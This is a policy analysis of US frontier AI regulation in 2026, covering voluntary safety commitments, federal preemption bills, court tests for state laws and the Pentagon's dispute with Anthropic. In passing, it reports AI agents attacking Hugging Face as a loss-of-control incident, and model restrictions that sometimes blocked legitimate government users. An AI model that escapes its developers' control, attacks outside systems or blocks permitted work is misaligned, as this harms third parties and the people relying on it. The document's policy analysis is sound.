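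The White House announced no means of enforcing the pledge. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called it "morally binding". He also said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although CAISI had been testing some of them since 2024. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the pledge "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, arguing that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risk.

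On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the Hugging Face attack. If that report is right, an internal team like the one the pledge requires would have helped only if executives had listened to it.

### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

In 2025, researchers wrote a detailed scoring guide for the eight commitments from 2023 and used it to score all 16 companies that had made them, based on each company's public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

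Results varied widely by promise. On six of the eight promises, at least one company scored 100%, so most were achievable. On five, at least one company scored zero. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero there, including Meta, Apple and Nvidia, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged about 54%.

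The researchers could score only public information, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures private, so a company that scored zero on securing its weights may still have protected them. The scores are better evidence of how much companies tell the public than of how safely they behave. Still, several of the commitments were promises to disclose information, and a company that disclosed nothing failed to meet those.

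The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Each scored at least 60%, and companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. One explanation is that membership and public attention push companies to keep their word. Another is that the first companies to sign were already doing the work, in which case the commitments changed little. The scores can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because there is no comparison with similar companies that promised nothing.

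This is a fairly encouraging sign for the June framework where the largest developers are concerned, but a discouraging one about the others. The researchers could do their work because the White House had published the commitments. The June framework's terms are secret, so nobody outside can write a scoring guide for them, and even a company that honours the framework completely cannot prove it to the public.

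### Is voluntary access worth having?

The framework's clearest advantage is speed. It took 60 days, while SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature and another three to take effect. Several months mattered in a year when Anthropic's hacking model appeared in April and the Hugging Face attack came in July.

Some secrecy also helps, because a published list of the attacks a model can carry out would interest criminals. Developers will share an unreleased model more readily if the government promises to protect it. The order requires this protection through rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. A company that cooperates willingly can also explain how its model works and where its own tests fell short, which an inspector with a warrant might struggle to learn.

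However, a developer can decline to submit a model. If each of five developers has a 90% chance of submitting its next model, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do so is 0.9^5, or about 59%. In practice they watch each other, so cooperation may spread, but so may refusal if one company gains by launching first. Third Way therefore wants mandatory vetting, with no public release for models that fail. That would require a new statute and a testing body with far more than $15 million.

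The public cannot check the results either. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, complained in August that the government would not reveal the evaluation criteria, the companies involved or the trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept claims about AI on "institutional faith", without verifiable evidence. The two organisations want different things from government, which makes their agreement somewhat more persuasive.

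Much of the secrecy seems unnecessary even by the administration's own reasoning. The benchmark's tests and a model's results may need to stay classified, but an attacker would learn almost nothing from the rules on who is covered, how the government picks trusted partners and what officials do after a bad result. Trump could publish those rules and let CAISI resume its reports without asking Congress. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to stop a release openly, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

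## Congress and the dispute over state AI laws

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026, although its members had produced four substantial proposals since June. All four would put binding safety duties on the leading developers, and three would let the federal government stop a dangerous model. The proposals differ mainly on what should happen to SB 53 and the laws that New York and Illinois based on it.

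### One developer under a floor, a ceiling and a freeze

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Congress can also write a preemption clause that displaces state law on a whole subject, even where a company could obey both. A president cannot override state law in either way by executive order alone.

Suppose a San Francisco developer earns $2 billion a year and has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires it to publish and follow a safety framework, report most incidents within 15 days, and protect safety staff who report dangers. Now suppose Congress passes a law that requires a framework and a yearly audit, allows 30 days for incident reports, and has no whistleblower protections.

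| Duty | SB 53 today | Federal floor | Federal ceiling | Three-year freeze with no federal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes, meeting both laws | Yes, meeting federal law only | No |
| Incident report | 15 days | 15 days to California, 30 to the federal government | 30 days | No |
| Yearly audit | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No |
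| A stricter state law passed in 2027 | Applies | Applies | Blocked | Blocked until the freeze ends |

The freeze in the last column suspends existing state laws and blocks new ones. A milder freeze would block only new laws, so SB 53 would stay in force but California could not enact AB 1, a bill that would put state-assigned evaluators inside frontier companies.

A federal ceiling can be stricter than the state law it replaces. In this example, the developer must undergo an audit that California does not require. But the developer's duties then depend on the federal text, and California can no longer fill gaps in it. A freeze on state laws that comes with federal duties works like a temporary ceiling. Two members of the House proposed roughly this in June 2026.

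### The failed moratorium and the president's order

The first serious proposal in Congress was to freeze state AI laws and offer nothing in return. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wrote a Senate version that tied the freeze to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a five-year compromise with him but then abandoned it, arguing that it left children and creative workers exposed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

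That number overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the provision once the compromise had collapsed. The vote showed that a freeze alone could not pass, but it did not show how senators would respond to preemption combined with real federal duties.

Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption late in 2025 by attaching it to the annual defence bill, but had to give up. Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, and asked presidential advisers to draft a preemption bill.

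The order contained exceptions for child safety, data centre infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI. The exceptions did not mention frontier safety laws, and they limited only what the advisers could propose to Congress, not what the task force could do.

Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* reports that on 20 March 2026 the White House published its requests to Congress under seven headings, including preemption of "cumbersome" state AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that, despite federal pressure, states were regulating AI more six months after the December order.

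### The June draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a preemption bill. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On 4 June 2026, they and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) records that OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework that week, while Sam Altman was meeting congressional leaders.

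The draft's main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in SB 53. They would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, report incidents, undergo audits and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

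It went beyond the state laws, including Illinois's audit requirement, by making each large developer hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by CAISI, to judge continuously whether the developer's safeguards were good enough.

In return, for three years states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Ball had already proposed a three-year national "learning period" in a model statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan argued in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the expiry date would force Congress to return to the subject.

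Readers disagreed about whether the freeze covered SB 53. Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, but Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish this from preempting them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave the state laws alone, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could displace all three. DLA Piper's reading is more natural, because a duty to assess a model's dangers is hard to separate from regulation of its development.

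House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group had already started advertising in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but did not think it justified overriding the states.

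### What the July bill would require

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a narrower version as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It divides developers into three tiers, and each higher tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A transparency report with each new model, and incident reports |
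| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A licensed verifier that continuously assesses the company's safeguards |

If the hypothetical San Francisco developer has spent $4 billion on AI in three years, it belongs to the middle tier and would get a yearly audit but not the continuous assessment.

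The bill is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Loss of control of a model counts as an incident even if nobody dies or is injured, so the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would probably have qualified. Theft of model weights counts too. A federal official would set minimum standards for frameworks, whereas California leaves those standards to the companies. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation per day, so publishing a framework 30 days late could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

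Its test for adequate safeguards is much weaker than it sounds. A verifier asks whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A hypothetical model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected cost of $10 billion, would pass if its expected benefits were worth $11 billion. The developer would be the obvious source for the estimate of benefits.

The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, may raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law. AB 1 would instead lower California's threshold.

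### What the July bill would do to state law

H.R. 9925 replaces the general freeze with a ban on state requirements on incident reporting, outside auditing and verification, and transparency about catastrophic risk. States keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their control over how businesses use AI.

The June draft would have blocked a wide range of laws for three years. The July bill would block fewer laws, but permanently. The clause refers to "new" obligations, which might suggest that existing laws survive, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, which removes most of the doubt.

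The preemption clause would take effect on enactment, but developers would then have a year to publish their first federal framework. The San Francisco developer could therefore spend up to a year with no enforceable framework. A supporter of the bill quoted by Capitol Releases asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. That change would be easy to make, and the sponsors would give up little by making it unless the early start is part of what industry wants.

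The federal bill would stop California from inspecting frontier companies but might still let the state slow them down. The ban on state auditing rules clearly covers the evaluators in California's AB 1. SB 27's cap on research computing falls outside the bill's three listed areas, so it might survive, although SB 27's monthly public reports probably would not. AB 1's shutdown power is also unlisted, but companies would argue that a similar federal power preempts it.

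The FRONTIER Act also lacks whistleblower protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees would have no way to report a violation of the federal rules. SB 53's protections for staff may remain, but they cover reports of danger and of breaches of California's law, much of which would no longer apply.

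State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue under the federal law. Trahan's office argued in June that sharing enforcement with the states would prevent the federal government from becoming a "single point of failure". But under H.R. 9925's section on verification, a federal lawsuit puts a state's existing case over the same violations on hold, so an administration that wanted to protect a company could file a case and then pursue it slowly.

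These changes won over some critics. The sponsors had spent seven weeks collecting comments, and the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases.

### A lawful way to stop a model

H.R. 9925 would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

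If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the government must justify the order. If the company applies on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order expires on 15 April, after 45 days, unless a final order with written findings replaces it. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires new findings.

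The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in the District of Columbia. Before then, it can challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A provisional order as short as the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic in June, which lasted 18 days, could therefore end before any judge considered whether it was justified.

The bill would still give companies more protection than they have now. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the government's use of older powers without due process for the company is a serious problem that Congress should fix soon. Under H.R. 9925, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own procedure. But officials could probably still use export law if they gave a different reason, such as access by foreign nationals.

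### From a freeze to a floor

The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one of the bill's sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, pressed in August for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. By early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the referral.

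In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) relayed the terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing a Reuters report based on aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could appeal to a federal court.

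These terms are closer to the vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. The draft would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the senators had not published any text or settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz had cancelled one committee vote before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

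On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Public Knowledge signed the letter, two months after endorsing a bill that would partly cap what states could require. Consumer Reports and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed, so support for state authority did not come only from AI safety groups.

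Two proposals for a federal floor followed on 19 November. Trahan proposed revising her approach so that states could set stricter rules than the federal ones. Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy stressed that the bill would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

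Trahan's move makes sense given what had changed since June, when she needed Obernolte and he wanted preemption. After Democrats won both chambers in November, she no longer needed a Republican partner to get a bill out of committee in the next Congress, but she did need fellow Democrats who had rejected her freeze. The summer's incidents had also weakened the argument that states should wait. This explanation rests largely on timing, and her July bill shows she was already retreating before the election. She may lose Obernolte's support over the floor.

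| Proposal | Main duties | Who would run it | State law | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Frameworks, incident reports, audits, licensed verifiers | CAISI, with federal and state attorneys general | Three-year freeze on laws about model development | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Similar duties in three tiers, plus emergency orders | Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general | Permanent ceiling in three areas | Full bill |
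| Senate talks (September) | Duty of care, and a power to block releases | Unsettled | Overrides state AI laws | None |
| SAFE AI Act (November) | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, emergency power | Federal government | Floor | Outline |

### One national rule or state authority

Obernolte and Trahan wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that AI would be governed either way, and that the remaining question was whether the country would have a clear national framework. Their argument is persuasive for frontier models because a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state effectively makes policy for people who cannot vote there. In a statement published by Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the July bill, contrasted its uniform standards with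 a fifty-state patchwork.

The three state laws do not conflict, so a patchwork is still mostly a prediction. The complaint about one will become stronger if California passes AB 1 or SB 27 and other states choose different thresholds or evaluators.

Small developers have a stronger complaint about other state laws. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. As Trahan's office pointed out, it has no size threshold, so it covers startups and open-source projects as well as OpenAI. But Congress could exempt small developers from that kind of rule without affecting laws that apply only to the richest companies.

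A second argument for federal control is that the national government has classified intelligence and specialists in nuclear and biological weapons, while California's emergency office has neither. That is a good reason for federal testing, but it doesn't explain why a state should have to stop requiring incident reports, since a federal minimum standard would allow both.

Supporters of state authority rely heavily on the fact that Congress has enacted few AI laws. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated in August, shows one AI bill enacted in this Congress, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images posted without consent. Carson called state lawmakers a "backstop" while Congress stalled. If Congress adopts a ceiling and then takes years to update it, nobody else can respond to a new danger. The June draft partly answered this objection by including an expiry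 date, so the July bill's lack of one is harder to defend.

States also serve as what CSIS calls "laboratories of democracy", testing ideas that Congress can copy. For example, H.R. 9925 takes its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word from SB 53, and its yearly audit closely resembles the one Illinois passed in May. Defenders of a national rule can reply that an experiment should end once it has produced results, but no state has yet held an audit under these laws.

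The most persuasive argument for accepting preemption is that Republicans who dislike new rules may vote for strong federal duties only if companies get relief from state laws in return. The trade might leave the public safer, because California cannot jail an executive for defying a federal order and has no access to classified tests. It is a bad trade if the federal duties turn out weak or nobody enforces them, because states could not easily get their powers back.

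A sensible compromise would preempt only the state duties that the federal law replaces, begin when the federal rules take effect, and expire unless Congress renews it. The San Francisco developer would then file one framework and one incident report, and California could still act on issues the federal law didn't cover.

### Narrower bills

The easiest way for officials to avoid the preemption dispute, if they cannot settle it, is to put CAISI into statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that on 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to do this and to authorise the centre's funding. The bill displaces no state law and, if enacted, would prevent a future president from abolishing the centre by order.

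A statute alone would not make CAISI effective. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, almost seven times its current $15 million, and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. But Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill, and CAISI would still depend on developers agreeing to share their models.

Another approach is to attach a measure to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and members are reluctant to vote down. Supporters of tighter controls on chip exports tried this in 2025. The Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, opposed it, and negotiators removed it from the final bill.

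Export controls are attractive because they act on physical goods and use an established federal power, which avoids a dispute with the states. They could slow foreign developers and weaken the argument that American rules would let China take the lead. But they don't directly make American models safer. Others can also try to attach their own measures to the defence bill, and in 2025 Republican leaders tried to use it for preemption. Negotiators working in private under a deadline can remove a measure with little explanation, as they did with both proposals.

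### Committees, the new majority and the president

Committee jurisdiction depends partly on which agency a bill puts in charge. The June draft relied on CAISI, which the House Science Committee has been working to establish in law. The July bill relies on a new Commerce Department official, and in the House its regular reports go to the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary committees, but not to Science. Each committee has a reason to prefer the version that gives it more to oversee.

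Other members have chosen different agencies. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says that in 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed mandatory testing by the Energy Department before release. After the Hugging Face attack, Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reported that a bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Merging these bills would mean asking several committee chairs to give up control.

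H.R. 9925 and every other bill that has not passed will die when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills come up for a vote, so Cruz will lose his chairmanship and Thune will lose control of the Senate schedule. A federal minimum standard will be much easier to get through committee than it was in June. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

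Congress can do some of this oversight without a new law. A committee can hold hearings, call executives to testify under oath and subpoena documents, including the White House's secret framework for testing models. Agencies may resist, but a chair can start without any Republican votes.

Legislation is harder. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support there. Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. His administration wants preemption, and in June it was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A strong federal floor conflicts with both positions because it would set strict requirements and let states go further.

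Democrats can refuse a weak deal because state laws stay in force while Congress argues. Companies have more to lose from a stalemate, especially if California passes AB 1. That would make them more eager for a federal deal, and they might accept stricter duties to get one. But a stalemate also leaves the country without a lawful federal procedure for stopping a dangerous model, which no state legislature can create.

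## Court cases over state AI laws and over military use of AI

Courts settle disputes over which government's AI rules apply and whether a government has exceeded its powers. No court had ruled on a frontier safety law by early December 2026, and nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. Two other disputes, over Colorado's law on AI discrimination and the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic, show how such a case might go.

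Congress has not preempted state AI laws, so an opponent of SB 53 would have to rely mainly on the Constitution. The most likely objections are that the law compels speech and burdens business in other states.

### When a state can make a company speak

The First Amendment protects companies' right to stay silent as well as their right to speak. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate what someone must say. Few laws survive this test, which requires the state to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

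In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court set a test for required commercial disclosures that is easier for states to meet. A lawyer's advertisement had failed to warn clients that they might owe costs if they lost. The Court held that a state can make a business give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the rule is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. The interest in that case was preventing deception, but some lower courts, including the Ninth Circuit, also accept other interests, such as public health.

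*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed the limits of that test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free and low-cost state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. It also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed centres, partly because California had shown only a hypothetical harm.

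The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied these ideas to technology companies in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar material. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because the reports were not commercial speech and forced companies to take positions on contested political categories. It suggested that California could have asked companies whether they moderated such material without making them publish definitions.

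### When a state law burdens other states

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden them excessively. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made it harder to challenge a state law over its effects on business in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Producers argued that the state was in effect regulating farms across the country. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that a law like California's, which treated in-state and out-of-state farmers alike, is not automatically invalid just because it changes how people do business elsewhere.

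Under an older balancing test, a court can still strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The justices disagreed about how to apply this test, but most would keep it in some form. The Court also distinguished California's ban on sales from a law that directly regulates transactions with no connection to the state.

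### Applying the tests to a safety framework

If a developer challenged SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework, the dispute would be over which First Amendment test applies, since the law clearly compels speech.

California would argue that *Zauderer* applies, because a statement such as "we test each model for help with biological weapons before release" is a fact about the company's own product. The developer would reply that a framework is not an advertisement, and that deciding which AI risks are catastrophic is a contested judgment, much like defining extremism.

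The developer's argument is weaker than X's was. SB 53 itself defines catastrophic risk, based on deaths and damage, and requires the company to describe how it handles that risk. The duty to summarise risk assessments is more open to challenge, because it requires the company to give its opinion of how dangerous its model is. In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit objected to a California law that made online businesses assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful material. Those reports went to the state confidentially, so sending an opinion to an agency instead of publishing it does not remove the problem.

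If the court applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would easily count as a compelling interest, but California would have more trouble showing that the law is narrowly tailored. The developer could say that the state should require safeguards directly instead of making companies write about them. That argument is awkward for legislators who chose disclosure because it was the mildest option. A rule about conduct, such as SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care, is harder to pass but less open to this objection.

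The interstate commerce challenge to SB 53 would probably fail. The law applies equally to companies inside and outside California, and many of the companies it burdens most are Californian. A developer can also post one document for the whole country.

The core duty to publish a framework would probably survive a court challenge, though this is less certain for the risk summaries. *X Corp.* does not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, so courts there could rule differently on the same wording. Another reason no one has sued is that the leading developers already publish frameworks, and Anthropic endorsed the law.

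### Applying the tests to a shutdown order

California's AB 1 would allow a state agency to order a developer to stop training and offering a dangerous model. Such an order regulates conduct, so the compelled-speech cases matter much less. The developer could still argue that the order restricts speech, since some courts have treated computer code as expression. If the state acted because the model was dangerous and not because of the views in its output, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny and ask whether the order restricts much more speech than it needs to. An order against publishing a model's weights would be harder to defend, because courts are especially suspicious of bans on publication.

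Interstate commerce is the larger problem, and the answer depends on what the agency stops:

- **Sales or use inside the state.** This resembles the pork law and is the easiest to defend.
- **Training inside the state, or training that managers there direct.** The state is regulating conduct within its borders, even if the effects reach further.
- **Training in another state by a company based there.** The state is close to regulating activity with which it has little connection. Sales to its residents give it some basis to act, but probably a weak one for controlling a distant data centre.

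A limited order may still have national effects, because a company that cannot reliably separate Californian users from others may have to switch off the model for everyone. Under *Ross*, that effect alone does not invalidate the order, but it increases the burden a court would weigh. Evidence of an imminent cyberattack could justify that burden, but a general worry about powerful AI probably could not.

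The company would also be entitled to due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond before the government takes something away. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. Due process limits the federal government as well as the states, whereas the Commerce Clause does not limit both in the same way.

### Colorado and the Justice Department

The federal government first joined a suit against a state AI law in April 2026, four months after Trump ordered a task force to bring such cases. Elon Musk's xAI had sued Colorado on 9 April over SB 24-205 and asked the court to block the law while the case continued, according to Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* (2026). The law was due to take effect on 30 June. It required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" and to disclose information about AI systems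 used for sensitive decisions, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The Justice Department moved to join xAI's case against Colorado's AI bias law on 24 April, seeking a declaration and an injunction against the law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). In its announcement, it argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. It objected that the law would require companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

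Cooper, Weaver and colleagues suggested in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the intervention could begin an effort to displace state AI laws through litigation. But the department's equal-protection argument is of little use against SB 53, whose duties do not depend on race or sex. The task force would need a different theory to challenge a frontier AI law, and the two discussed above are the obvious candidates.

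Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on whether it was constitutional. The suit may have added to the pressure for repeal, but legislators were already trying to amend and delay the law, so the repeal is poor evidence of what the task force can do alone.

States also go to court as plaintiffs. On 14 October, attorneys general from eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that they used existing laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. The First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial claims. A published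 safety framework could help future plaintiffs because it gives them specific statements to compare with what the company did.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested the government's power as a buyer. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for this work barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system identifies and attacks a target without a human deciding to.

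In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous attacks and surveillance but gave up most of the others, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous attacks and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

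On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under two procurement statutes. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

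Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review one of the designations, and that the company's other claims generally have to start in a different court. The two courts reached nearly opposite conclusions.

| Issue | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
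|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was the designation justified? | No, and the stated reasons looked like a pretext | Yes, the Pentagon had ample support |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it followed from a refused contract term |
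| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice and a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

The courts disagree partly because they were applying different statutes. Judge Rita Lin in California had to decide whether an American company in a contract dispute was an "adversary". The statute before the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) has broader wording and also lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons.

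The judges also interpreted the facts differently. The Pentagon's original four-page memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found that this was impossible, because the company cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The D.C. Circuit majority considered this fear reasonable, because Anthropic trains restrictions into its models and these had sometimes blocked government users. But in the incident Lin discusses, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

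On the free-speech question, the judges interpreted the same few weeks differently. Judge Gregory Katsas, in the majority opinion quoted by Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had advocated limits on AI for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. Lin replied, in effect, that the contract limits had also existed for years without punishment. The public argument was new, and the memorandum cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust.

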